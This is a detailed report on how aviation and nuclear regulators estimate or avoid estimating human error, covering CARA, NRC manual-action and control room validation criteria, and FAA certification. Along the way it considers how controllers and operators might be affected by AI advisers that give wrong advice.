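| Notice an unexpected change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
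| Respond to a visual change, such as highlighting | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Identify a routine conflict between aircraft | 0.01 | None: provisional value |
| Search the display or flight strips, with some confusable information | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Give an instruction without a verbal slip | 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Respond to a unique, trusted alarm with sound and light | 0.0004 | None |

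Analysts then choose the error-producing conditions, CARA's name for performance shaping factors that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, the most by which it can multiply the probability. The maximum is 11 for time pressure, for instance, and 5 for poor feedback from the display. Because few situations are that bad, analysts also judge the assessed proportion of effect, from 0.05 for a very weak influence to 1 for the full one. If $G$ is the probability for the generic task, $E_i$ the maximum effect of each condition and $A_i$ its assessed proportion, the human error probability is

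$$P = G \times \prod_i \left[(E_i - 1)A_i + 1\right]$$

Suppose the airport in the earlier example requires its controllers to search the display for swapped labels before they clear an aircraft onto a runway. The generic probability for an active search is 0.005. The analyst judges that time pressure has a fifth of its maximum effect, which multiplies the probability by (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3. Poor feedback has a quarter of its maximum effect, which multiplies it by (5 − 1) × 0.25 + 1 = 2. The result is 0.005 × 3 × 2 = 0.03, nearly twice the provider's limit of 0.0155. If better feedback removes the second condition, the probability falls to 0.015, which is within the limit.

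But the display passes only narrowly. If another analyst put the proportion for time pressure at 0.25 instead of 0.2, the result would be 0.0175 and the display would fail. Neither analyst could use the formula to show that the other was wrong. The generic probability is even more uncertain, since its published interval alone puts the final figure anywhere between 0.006 and 0.06. The calculation is more useful to the provider for finding what to improve than for deciding whether a borderline design is acceptable.

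CARA multiplies the effects of its conditions, whereas the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA adds them. Factors of 3 and 2 would raise the base probability sixfold in CARA but fourfold in IDHEAS-ECA. Multiplication can also produce probabilities above 1. For example, the base error probability for a controller who has to notice an unexpected change is 0.3, and complex traffic at half its maximum effect multiplies that by 5.5. The result is 1.65, which an analyst can only treat as certain failure.

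The choice of task type can matter much more than the conditions. If the airport relied on controllers to notice swapped labels unprompted, they would miss 30%. Highlighting the affected labels would reduce that to 13%, which is still far too high, while a dedicated alarm would reduce it to 0.04%. But if the alarm failed to detect one swap in ten, and controllers missed 30% of those undetected swaps, they would miss about 3% overall and the airport would again exceed its limit. Controllers who had come to depend on the alarm might miss more.

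### Where CARA's numbers came from

Gibson and Kirwan wanted reviewers to be able to trace every generic probability to its data. They drew on an existing database of human errors, published experiments on air traffic control, and errors recorded in simulations, and used expert judgment where needed. When several studies covered one type of task, they preferred to combine the results with a geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude. This prevents one high value from dominating, but it can make the risk look too low. For example, if the error probability is 0.001 in half of all situations and 0.1 in the other half, people will fail in about 5% of cases, but the geometric mean is only 1%.

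Four of the 13 generic probabilities were "holding values" that still needed data. They covered identifying routine conflicts, solving moderately complex conflicts, planning how aircraft enter and leave a sector of airspace, and managing routine traffic. Those tasks make up much of a controller's job and are natural ones for an AI adviser to support. The maximum effects of the error-producing conditions had a weaker basis. Gibson and Kirwan took them from other methods, including some developed for nuclear plants, and planned to validate them against incident data.

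In a trial, CARA was used to make 27 estimates across three safety cases, which covered a landing guidance system, a display showing the position and identity of aircraft at an airport, and an airport procedure in low visibility. The cases were chosen because each already contained some estimates of human error. The trial could therefore show that CARA can replace such estimates, but not how well it would work where none existed.

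For the landing system, most of CARA's results were within a factor of ten of earlier ones from HEART. Gibson and Kirwan called this a positive sign of convergence but stressed that they had not tested either method's reliability. The agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because CARA borrows HEART's formula and some of its maximum effects. A factor of ten would also be enough to change the verdict on the airport display. CARA did fit the work better, because it used six generic task types, whereas the HEART analysts had forced every task into two, and it needed fewer error-producing conditions.

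In the other two cases, CARA raised some earlier estimates and lowered others. The analysts of the airport display had relied on expert judgment about broad tasks, so Gibson and Kirwan first had to break those tasks down with simple fault trees. The most useful result was that CARA drew attention to points about the display that the previous analysis had overlooked, such as the value of a dedicated alarm with sound and light. Gibson and Kirwan did not report comparing any of the 27 estimates with errors counted in operation.

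### Controllers with AI advice

CARA lists "trust in system" as an error-producing condition but assigns it no maximum effect. An analyst can therefore record that controllers trust an AI adviser too much, but cannot use CARA to calculate how much that raises the chance of error. None of CARA's 13 generic tasks is to judge a solution proposed by a computer. The closest are probably searching a display and solving a conflict, but controllers who are given an answer may do both less carefully. Gibson and Kirwan accepted that CARA's approach did not focus on errors of commission, such as carrying out a wrong recommendation.

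There is little public evidence that providers still use CARA. When Gibson and Kirwan described the safety-case trials, EUROCONTROL was reviewing the method and had not yet released it for use. SKYbrary's *Controller Action Reliability Assessment* (2022) defines CARA and refers readers to the same trials, but does not show that anyone uses it today. No published safety case appears to have applied CARA to AI advice for controllers.

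Kirwan has since worked on a different approach to AI. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) tried out their framework on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype that helps controllers decide the order of aircraft. Assessors rate ten areas, including safety, human factors and liability, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. They repeat the assessment as the design matures, so that a poor rating can lead to changes before anyone applies for approval. Stroeve and colleagues exclude generative AI and systems that keep adapting.

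They describe their insights as qualitative so far, because AI for cockpits and control rooms is still in research and development. They also point out that fault trees were developed for physical parts that break, and that the method has known limits when applied to AI and human factors. In their view, a safety assessment has to follow how controllers, software and traffic respond to one another, including when nothing has failed. This is a serious difficulty for CARA because it supplies one probability for one task at a time, even if controllers check less carefully as they get used to the software. But a rating of "tolerable" cannot replace the 0.0155 in the airport calculation, so a provider that wants to quantify risk would still need a numerical estimate.

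The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation and runs the air traffic service, so its advice on AI is also relevant to the systems it builds and buys. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers FAA systems that generate alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend ways to resolve a conflict. It applies to air traffic control, traffic flow management and equipment maintenance. It deals mainly with the design of decision support tools, and its intended readers include software developers and the managers who acquire such systems for the FAA.

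The guidance's stated purpose does not include setting an error probability or any other performance measure that controllers must meet. *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*, the US Transportation Research Board's record of the project, includes evaluation in its title. Evaluation would cover testing how controllers perform with a tool, but such testing would be required only if the FAA wrote it into a contract or a rule.

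## Nuclear manual actions: showing that operators can act in time

Even in nuclear power, the NRC does not always ask for a human error probability. Some plants rely on operators to leave the control room during a fire and work valves or breakers by hand. The NRC can accept these actions if the plant shows that they are feasible and reliable. Reviewers apply the criteria in the agency's 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852). Plants may use human reliability analysis to identify which fires and actions to consider, but the NRC neither requires nor expects it.

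The need for these actions goes back to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which damaged the cables of safety systems meant to back each other up. Operators shut the plant down partly by hand. In 1980 the NRC required older plants to protect at least one set of shutdown equipment wherever two sets share an area. A plant can use a three-hour fire barrier, or it can use a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of clear space if it also adds fire detectors and automatic suppression. An older plant that wants to rely on operators instead needs an exemption.

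### Possible once, or dependable

An action is feasible if operators can complete it before the harm it is meant to prevent. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that an action is feasible, but not that it is reliable. For an action to be reliable, the NRC expects different crews to be able to repeat it under somewhat varying conditions "with a high success rate", but it does not specify a rate.

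In 2004 the NRC convened six experts, five of them its own staff, to help develop the criteria. They discussed an example of the reliability they wanted, 95% confidence that the probability of failure was no more than 0.01, but thought specific numerical goals impractical. To demonstrate that level of reliability by trials alone, crews would have to perform the action 299 times without a failure. The NRC settled for at least one successful demonstration by one randomly selected crew. A single success is compatible with almost any failure rate, so most of the evidence for reliability has to come from the other criteria and from spare time.

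### What the plant has to show

The plant's engineers first calculate the time available, for example how long a stuck valve can stay open before the reactor is in danger. They count from the worst moment the fire could cause the fault. If operators have several hours for a simple task, a short justification may be enough. If they have only tens of minutes for a complicated one, the NRC concedes that its all-or-nothing criteria may not work. The plant can then change its design or adopt a risk-informed fire standard, which takes probabilities into account.

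Operators must be able to reach the equipment, work there and leave safely, despite heat, smoke, radiation, noise or poor light. The NRC generally gives no credit for an action in a place exposed to the fire, or where smoke could seriously affect visibility. The equipment and its power, cables and cooling must also work after the fire. Fire damage can jam a motor-operated valve so that nobody can turn it by hand. Keys, ladders and breathing apparatus have to be in known places.

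Operators need instruments that show the action is needed, guide them through it and confirm that it worked. They should have other readings to check a suspect one against, because a single failed power supply can corrupt several readings that look normal together. Any radios or phones they need must survive the fire and remain usable in noise and through a breathing mask.

Written procedures must cover every action, and each operator who might perform an action must be trained in it. Every shift must have enough people to perform the actions, not counting anyone who would be fighting the fire or running the control room.

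In the demonstration, the plant times a crew from the first sign of fire until the crew confirms the action has worked. Control room staff work in the simulator, and other operators travel through the plant and handle the equipment where they safely can. Managers should not lay out the tools beforehand or choose only from recently trained crews. For complex actions, the plant should repeat the demonstration until every crew has taken part. If a crew runs out of time, the plant can assign more people or move equipment closer and try again. These demonstrations cover particular actions, and the NRC has separate methods for validating a whole control room.

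### Extra time in place of a probability

A drill cannot reproduce everything that might slow people down in a fire. The crew may meet toxic gas, a locked door, a stiff handwheel or fire hoses across the floor. Another crew may be slower than the one the plant timed, because people differ in strength, memory and how they react to smoke and pressure. The NRC therefore expects the plant to show that operators would have time to spare, and it uses this extra time in place of measuring each effect. A more realistic drill leaves less uncertainty, so less extra time is needed. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method compares similar times to calculate a probability, but here the action either passes or fails.

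The 2004 panel tried to decide how much extra time was enough. In its first example, operators had about 20 minutes to pull fuses before a fire could open the reactor's relief valves. They needed 9 minutes, including 5 to detect and locate the fire. The experts' first estimates of the extra time ranged from 1 to 30 minutes. After discussion, the range narrowed to 9 to 18 minutes, and most estimates were close to a doubling of the original 9. The action would just pass, because doubling gives 18 minutes.

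In a second example, where the valves had already opened, estimates from five of the six experts implied multiplying the time by at least 2.7. The experts had to rush and could not revise their answers. The panel eventually recommended a single factor of at least 2, provided that plants made their demonstrations realistic. A search had found no suitable data for setting the factor, so it is based on expert judgment, as many human error probabilities are. Agreement reached by comparing answers is weak evidence that the answers are right.

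One reason to time people is that their own estimates can be far too low. The NRC reported that staff had expected to need 30 minutes for some complex actions, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90.

### A fire at Wolf Creek, minute by minute

Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* (2014) applies the criteria to a plant in Kansas. In one scenario, a fire in a cable room in the building that houses the control room could open valves that drain coolant from the reactor or lower its pressure, and start a pump that sprays water into the containment building. An operator would have to open a breaker to stop the pump, then close an air supply valve to shut the other valves. The company calculates that the reactor can tolerate the open valves for 50 minutes.

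| Stage | Minutes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors signal the fire | 1 | 1 |
| Control room recognizes the need to act | 7 | 8 |
| Operator opens the breaker | 6 | 14 |
| Operator closes the air valve | 15 | 29 |
| Allowance for uncertainty | 13 | 42 |
| Remaining margin | 8 | 50 |

The company adds standard allowances of three minutes for electronic doors that may need a key, two for entering a radiation area, three for differences between people, and one for each instruction that the operator has to repeat back. If the fire could knock out the radios and the public address system, it also adds time to walk back to the control room between tasks.

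This plan would fail a strict doubling test. Diagnosis and the two tasks take 28 minutes, and twice that is 56. But the company makes other cautious assumptions: that every fault occurs the moment the fire starts, and that the operator deals with the less urgent task first. The NRC approved an earlier revision of the evaluation in 2010. A fixed factor would have been easier to check, but would not have accounted for the caution already built into the timeline.

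Suppose the control room had an AI adviser that cut the diagnosis from 7 minutes to 1. If its advice were right, the margin would grow from 8 minutes to 14. If it named the wrong valve, the operator might take 9 minutes to reach and work that valve and 5 to walk back, the times Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation uses for one set of steam valves. That would use up the whole margin, without counting the time needed to realize the advice was wrong and diagnose the fault again. Only the 13-minute allowance would remain, and the operator might need that for locked doors and the other delays it was meant to cover.

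Extra time protects well against slow responses, but it protects against a wrong action only if somebody notices the mistake. A harmful action could also shorten the time available. If a plant used the six minutes saved by an adviser to justify a tighter schedule, it would be most exposed when the adviser was wrong.

The NRC's criteria neither mention software that recommends actions nor forbid its use in the demonstration. The NRC wants crews to use the equipment they would have in a real fire, which suggests they could use a decision aid if its power, cables and data would survive the fire and if the procedures and training covered it. A drill with correct advice cannot test how the crew handles wrong advice, so a reviewer could reasonably ask the plant to time crews with correct advice, with wrong advice and without the aid, and to base the margin on the slowest time.

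### The rule that the NRC withdrew

The NRC once planned to let plants use manual actions without requesting an exemption each time. In the early 1990s, problems emerged with the testing of Thermo-Lag, a widely used fire barrier material, which turned out not to protect for the required time. Instead of replacing it, some plants relied on operators without the NRC's approval. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that this broke the rules. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replied that the practice was widespread and reflected how companies had understood past practice and the NRC's guidance.

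The NRC developed a rulemaking plan in 2003 and published the proposed rule in *Fire Protection Program* (2005). The rule would have made manual actions a fourth way to comply, provided that the area also had fire detectors and automatic suppression. It required a time margin but did not specify how large. In the accompanying explanation, the NRC cited the panel's factor of at least 2, under which an action that took 15 minutes would need at least 30 minutes available. The NRC asked the public whether a range of 2 to 4 would be better, and whether very short actions needed a minimum amount of extra time, such as 10 minutes.

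The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the plan. The obvious argument against it is that people are less dependable than walls, and the NRC's staff had already conceded in 2003 that replacing a rated barrier with human action can increase risk. The agency answered that any increase would be minimal if the actions were feasible and reliable, and that detectors and suppression systems would still provide protection.

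Industry objected to a single fixed time margin. In March 2006 the NRC withdrew the rule because it would not have significantly reduced the number of exemption requests. The agency still put the criteria into NUREG-1852, which presents the factor of 2 only as an illustration.

The Nuclear Energy Institute then complained that the NRC was imposing a withdrawn rule through a document of lower standing. A group of boiling water reactor owners argued that the criteria added new worst-case assumptions to old ones, and that the risk avoided did not justify the effort. The NRC replied that the uncertainties were real, and that a rule of this kind has to cover all actions because it cannot rank them by their importance to risk. A drawback of doing without probabilities is that a plant may have to put as much effort into an action that hardly affects its overall risk as into one that matters a great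 deal.

### Four minutes to spare at Peach Bottom

Without the rule, plants kept applying for exemptions. The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Unit Nos. 2 and 3* (2011) approved 17 manual actions at a plant in Pennsylvania. The owner had asked for 31 but withdrew 14 that it no longer needed. Most of the areas involved had no automatic fire suppression, so the proposed rule would not have covered them. This helps explain why the rule would have made so few applications unnecessary.

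| Manual action | Minutes needed, at most | Minutes allowed | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a breaker's auxiliary equipment to another power source (Action B) | 45 | 120 | 75 |
| Pull fuses to keep power flowing (Action C) | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Connect a battery charger to another supply (Action D) | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| Two actions after a turbine building fire (Actions U and V) | 56 | 60 | 4 |

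For every action in the table except pulling the fuses, the time needed includes a standard 30 minutes for diagnosis. Control room staff would know at once whether the fuses had to come out, so the owner added no diagnosis time for that action. The turbine building actions take 26 minutes without the 30 minutes and would pass a doubling test, but they would fail badly with it included. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether operators are likely to need the 30 minutes or whether it is already a safety margin.

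The NRC acknowledged that four of the 17 actions had margins of 20% or less, but accepted them. It pointed out that the times were based on the most limiting information, and that the actions were a fallback in case other fire protection failed. In most cases, it saw no credible fire that would make them necessary. It also cited the installed fire protection as one reason for finding the actions reliable. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs several reactors, had earlier asked to let such features offset the time margin, and the NRC had answered that they were not the subject of NUREG-1852.

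These features make it less likely that an operator will have to act, but they do not make the operator more likely to succeed. The agency justified actions with four minutes to spare partly by judging the fires improbable, and it did not have to say how improbable. A risk assessment would have quantified the chance of fire and the chance of human failure separately.

### Operators as a backup for digital controls

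The NRC uses similar reasoning for digital systems that shut down or cool a reactor automatically. Several channels may run the same software, so one flaw could disable them all. A plant may count on operators as the backup if they have enough time to act and have displays and controls that the same flaw cannot disable.

The Standard Review Plan, the NRC's manual for its reviewers, again compares the time available with the time operators need. The applicant estimates both, allows a margin and checks the estimate by having operators perform the actions, including in a simulator. Reviewers look more closely at complex actions and short margins, such as those under 30 minutes. Most of these actions take place in the control room, so a simulator can reproduce them better than a fire drill can reproduce smoke in a corridor.

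An AI adviser could undermine this backup if it took its data from the failed digital system. Operators might then lose the automatic protection and receive bad advice at the same time. The displays meant to be independent would help only if operators checked them before following the advice.

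## Nuclear control rooms: validating operators and equipment together

When a company designs a new control room, or replaces much of an old one, the NRC wants evidence that crews can run the whole plant from it. Its regulations require the control room to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles but set no standard for crew performance. Reviewers judge crew performance using the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), a non-binding manual usually called NUREG-0711. The 2012 edition is still in use; in the abstract of the NRC's latest guidelines on displays and controls, O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) refer to it for the detailed review procedures.

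### Twelve elements

NUREG-0711 divides a human factors engineering program into twelve elements, which roughly follow the order of design. The applicant sets up a qualified team (program management) and studies what went wrong at similar plants (operating experience review). It identifies the functions that keep the plant safe and decides which of them to give to people (functional requirements analysis and function allocation). It breaks those people's work into tasks (task analysis) and decides who is needed to do them (staffing and qualifications). It also lists the human actions that matter most to safety (treatment of important human actions).

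In the next three elements, the applicant designs the displays and controls, writes the procedures and plans the training. The tenth element, verification and validation, tests the result. Design implementation then checks that the plant as built matches the design that passed, and human performance monitoring is a program to detect any later decline.

### Choosing the important actions

The list of important human actions determines where much of the effort goes. Applicants compile it from the probabilistic risk assessment and from conventional safety analyses, in which engineers assume a particular accident and sometimes credit an operator with stopping it. The conventional analyses also cover what operators would do if digital controls failed. An action credited in these analyses stays on the list even if the risk assessment shows that it hardly affects the plant's overall risk.

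Analysts commonly use two measures of how much an operator's action matters to risk. They assume the operator always fails and see how far the risk rises, or assume the operator never fails and see how far it falls. If an analyst sets the human error probability too low, the action looks more important by the first measure and less important by the second. An applicant who uses both measures is therefore less likely to leave an action off the list because of one bad estimate.

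Before 2012 the NRC called this element "human reliability analysis". Its risk specialists still review the method used to identify risk-important actions, but the human factors reviewers mainly need the list. For each action on the list, the applicant has to explain how the design, procedures and training make errors less likely and help operators notice and correct them.

### Crews, simulator and scenarios

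Integrated system validation is a set of performance tests in which operators use the finished equipment, software and procedures together. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) developed the NRC's criteria in *Integrated System Validation*. They explain that the performance of a complex system depends on how its components interact as well as on whether each is reliable. Engineers used to call a system validated once they had shown that its components were reliable.

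The people who run the tests must not have worked on the design. The crews should resemble those who will run the plant, normally licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers, and should vary in age, skill and experience. The NRC does not want crews chosen because they perform well, or operators who took part in earlier evaluations. The crews train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios.

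The simulator has to reproduce the whole control room, including controls that no scenario requires, because an operator might reach for the wrong one. It should match the real room's lighting and noise and present information with the same delays as in the plant.

The scenarios must include every important human action, along with normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. Some should go beyond what the procedures cover. In the NRC's example, a steam generator tube ruptures while the radiation monitors that would reveal the leak are out of order, so the crew has to infer the cause from small changes in pressure and water level. Other scenarios overload the crew, or follow a long quiet period with a burst of alarms. Some should be designed to provoke errors, to see whether the crew recovers. The NRC warns applicants not to favor textbook accidents or scenarios they expect to go well.

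There are too few crews for random assignment to even out the differences between them. The NRC therefore wants each crew to face a similar range of scenarios, in a varied order. Otherwise the least experienced crew might get all the hard scenarios, and nobody could tell whether the crew or the scenario had caused a poor result.

### Measures and verdicts

The applicant measures the plant and the people separately. The examples below are for an accident in which the reactor loses cooling.

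| Measure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant performance | Whether systems and functions stay within limits | Lowest water level in the reactor |
| Main tasks | Speed, accuracy, missed actions and wrong actions | Minutes until emergency cooling starts |
| Interface tasks | Work needed to use the displays | Time spent looking for the right screen |
| Situation awareness | Whether the crew's understanding matches the plant's condition | Whether the crew knows which valve has stuck |
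| Workload | Mental and physical demands | Operators' ratings after the scenario |

The applicant also checks physical matters, such as whether operators can reach the controls.

Plant measures alone can miss a poor design because, as O'Hara and colleagues point out, skilled operators often compensate for it, keeping the plant within limits while the crew is close to the limit of what it can handle. Observers measuring the main tasks also record harmful actions, which most risk assessments leave out, as well as omissions.

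Each measure needs a criterion, which can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of one or more existing control rooms, or expert judgment. The applicant proposes the criteria and says which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the results. This gives the applicant considerable freedom. For example, if a company made water level a pass-or-fail measure and used workload only to explain the results, the design could pass with an exhausted crew that kept the water level within limits. Reviewers can object, and they are supposed to see the scenarios and criteria in detail. The NRC does not accept a promise to develop a method later.

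If performance misses a criterion, the applicant records a discrepancy. If the measure was pass-or-fail, the applicant must resolve it before the design is accepted. O'Hara and colleagues advise looking for the cause first, since the fault may lie in the test, the training or the staffing rather than the displays. The applicant then checks whether the discrepancy points to a wider problem, changes the design and normally repeats the kind of test that revealed the discrepancy. The applicant must also correct lesser discrepancies that could affect safety, or justify leaving them.

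In a paper for a 2015 workshop, published by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) in *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), Pedro Trueba Alonso of the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom describes validation as one activity in a crowded construction schedule. Important recommendations that emerge at the very end can be very hard to carry out, so he recommends partial validations earlier, while the design can still change. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness*, a conference paper on control room modernization, goes further and argues that repeated tests of prototypes can form the basis of a safety case. The NRC also encourages early tests, but it treats them as part of design work and still expects a final validation.

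### From a few crews to the real plant

A validation might involve only a handful of crews, yet the NRC has to decide whether many others will perform acceptably for decades. O'Hara and colleagues break that inference into four questions:

- Did the simulator, crews and scenarios represent the real plant?
- Did the measures capture the aspects of performance that matter to safety?
- Did the way the team ran the tests distort the results?
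- Do the data support a conclusion about performance beyond the trials?

On the last question, they assume that performance is unacceptable until the applicant shows otherwise. If they instead assumed a design was acceptable until the data proved it wasn't, a company could improve its chances of approval by testing fewer crews, because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to prove a design unacceptable.

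O'Hara and colleagues recommend statistical inference where the data allow it, but say they often will not. The tests cover so many conditions that there may be few results under any one of them. Averages can also mislead, because crews may use different acceptable strategies. For example, one crew might exceed a recommended rate of change in reactor power to avoid an automatic shutdown. Evaluators need to know whether any single trial would fall outside the safe range, rather than how crews do on average. If the sample is too small for a statistical test, O'Hara's team would compare the spread of the results with the limit and judge whether the margin is large enough.

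Suppose six crews take 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 and 20 minutes to start emergency cooling, and the limit is 30 minutes. All six pass, but a pass count alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The times themselves give 95% confidence that more than 99% of crews would meet the limit, if crews' times follow a normal distribution. With a limit of 21 minutes, all six crews would still pass, but the times would give the same confidence for only about three quarters of crews.

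The weak point is the assumption that crews' times follow a normal distribution. A crew that misunderstands the accident may never start the cooling, rather than start it a few minutes later than the others, and six successful crews provide little evidence of how often that would happen. The organizers of the 2015 workshop were still asking whether inferential statistics are meaningful for control room validation.

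In NUREG-0711, the NRC asks applicants to document the "statistical and logical bases" for their conclusion and to allow for performance varying somewhat more in the plant than in the tests, but it does not set a minimum number of crews or a confidence level. O'Hara and colleagues describe a successful program as one that has "failed to invalidate the design". They also list differences between tests and real operation that no simulator removes. Crews in a test expect something to go wrong and do not have to weigh safety against the cost of shutting down a real plant.

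### Does a validation have to confirm the probabilities?

The probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) helps to decide which actions crews perform in the tests, and the results go back to the risk analysts. Applicants have to validate the assumptions behind the human error probabilities. NUREG-0711 gives as examples the strategies that crews use to diagnose a problem and make decisions. It states that these assumptions "should be validated for dominant sequences", meaning the accident sequences that contribute most to risk, and that this should happen "before the final quantification stage of the PRA".

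The crews enter the simulator before the final probabilities exist, and the validation criteria do not require the applicant to confirm them afterward. A few crews could not confirm them anyway, since confirming even a probability of 0.01 takes about 300 faultless trials.

Testing an assumption can still change an estimated probability a great deal. The earlier feed-and-bleed estimate of 0.029 assumed that crews would need about 12 minutes to recognize the situation and decide what to do. If crews in the simulator took about 20 minutes instead, the chance of running out of time would rise from 1.9% to about 17%, and the human error probability would be about six times as high. The validation would have shown that the 12-minute assumption was wrong, although it would not have measured the human error probability itself.

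### A smaller review for some new reactors

The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors with conventional control rooms. Some newer designs have few operators on site, or none, and rely on natural processes to cool the fuel. Part 53, the licensing route for reactors of any technology, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the NRC. It is optional, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Reviewers can follow the five steps in the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) instead of applying all twelve elements of NUREG-0711 to every such plant.

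1. Characterize the plant: what it does, who or what runs it, and which human actions its safety depends on.
2. Target the features that may need review because they matter to risk or safety, or because there is little experience with them.
3. Screen the applicant's human factors work for the activities that matter most to those features.
4. Grade the review by choosing which standards to apply.
5. Assemble the plan, with methods, staff and a schedule.

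For a small reactor that cools itself, reviewers might concentrate on whether its operators really have little to do. For a site where one operator watches six reactors, they would probably focus on that operator's workload and ask whether the company had tested its staffing plan with several reactors having problems at once.

Every plan for an operating license under Part 53 still covers subjects such as how the applicant divided functions between people and machines and how many staff it needs, unless the underlying requirement does not apply. If an applicant claims that no human action is important, reviewers should check that the methods behind the claim were sound. Otherwise, an applicant that overlooked an important action would also escape the review meant to catch the oversight.

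Applicants do not have to carry out every activity in NUREG-0711, so a full integrated system validation can no longer be assumed. Unlike the version proposed in 2024, the final rule also lets applicants use other systematic evaluations of risk instead of a probabilistic one, so a plant could identify its important human actions without estimating the probability of human error in each.

### What the NRC has said about AI

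The NRC's main publications on AI are much more general than its validation criteria. Its AI strategic plan, issued in 2023 for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, sorts possible uses by how much they leave to the machine. An AI adviser in the control room would be at the second of four levels, where software makes recommendations that could affect safety and a person checks them and carries them out. The plan is mostly about preparing the agency to review such systems.

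In 2024 the Southwest Research Institute examined the NRC's regulatory guides for gaps that AI might expose. The problems it identified included guides that assume a person performs an action, and guidance on training and human factors engineering. The same year, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper of principles for developing AI systems, which covers human and organizational factors. The main text of the 2026 guidance on scaled reviews discusses automation but does not single out AI. None of these three documents sets an error rate for operators who use AI, or a test they must pass.

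Early uses of AI in the nuclear industry have not involved decisions about the reactor. In 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced a generative AI tool to search plant documents at its Diablo Canyon plant in California.

How the NRC would validate an AI adviser must therefore be inferred from criteria written for other equipment. Part of that inference is well supported. In 1997, O'Hara and colleagues listed decision aids among the equipment that test scenarios should cover, and the NRC wants scenarios in which operators monitor an important automatic system. The criteria cover wrong advice less clearly. NUREG-0711 lists lost displays and alarms among equipment failures, but not a working display that gives a plausible but mistaken recommendation. A reviewer who wanted that failure tested could cite the criterion that some scenarios should provoke human error.

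Even then, the result would probably overstate how well the operators perform. Crews in a simulator are already alert for trouble, and after one piece of bad advice they would be suspicious of the next. An operator whose adviser had been right every day for a year would have much less reason to check its advice.

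## Aircraft certification: why crew error is not given a probability

A company that wants to sell a new airliner must show that any equipment failure that could cause a catastrophe will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. It does not have to estimate how often pilots make mistakes. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) states that numerical estimates of crew error "are not currently considered feasible".

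The FAA took almost the same position in the previous edition, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), but without the word "currently". It added that manufacturers could take "full credit" for tasks that crews could realistically be expected to perform correctly, which means the calculation assumes that crews never fail at them.

The FAA expects failures with more severe effects to be rarer. The binding rule, Section 25.1309, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. The figure of one in a billion comes from the circular, which is not binding.

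| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

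### Why equipment gets a number and pilots do not

The limit of one in a billion began with Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave systems a limit of one accident per 10 million hours. The regulators later divided this among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, which limited each to one per billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

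The budget therefore never covered most accidents, including those in which a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain. It is less clear whether the budget covers an accident in which a system fails and the pilots could have corrected the problem but did not.

The FAA does not explain in the circular why it considers estimates of crew error infeasible. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a guide from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), gives a fuller explanation. Drawing on FAA and EASA guidance, GAMA tells manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict how likely an error is, or all the sequences of events it might be part of. The FAA does not ban such estimates. In separate guidance that GAMA quotes, it says that crew error probabilities usually cannot be predicted, but that a manufacturer who uses a quantitative approach should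 establish its validity.

The FAA has made exceptions to its use of numbers for software and some evacuation equipment as well as for pilots. In 1988 it considered it infeasible to assess how many software errors remained after testing, so it relied on controls over how companies develop software. It excludes some evacuation equipment from the probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. In each case, the FAA has replaced a doubtful probability with requirements that it can check. Nuclear regulators also lack good data on rare human errors but still ask for estimates, so they and the FAA disagree partly about whether a poor estimate is better than none.

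### Three checks before a crew gets credit

Suppose a generator can overheat, and the crew must disconnect it within two minutes to prevent a dangerous fire. If the manufacturer relies on the crew to do this, the FAA expects the manufacturer to make three checks.

1. The aircraft provides the warning. Its sensors and logic must always detect the overheating, whatever the cause, phase of flight or operating conditions.
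2. The crew will recognize the warning.
3. The crew can reasonably be expected to disconnect the generator correctly and in time.

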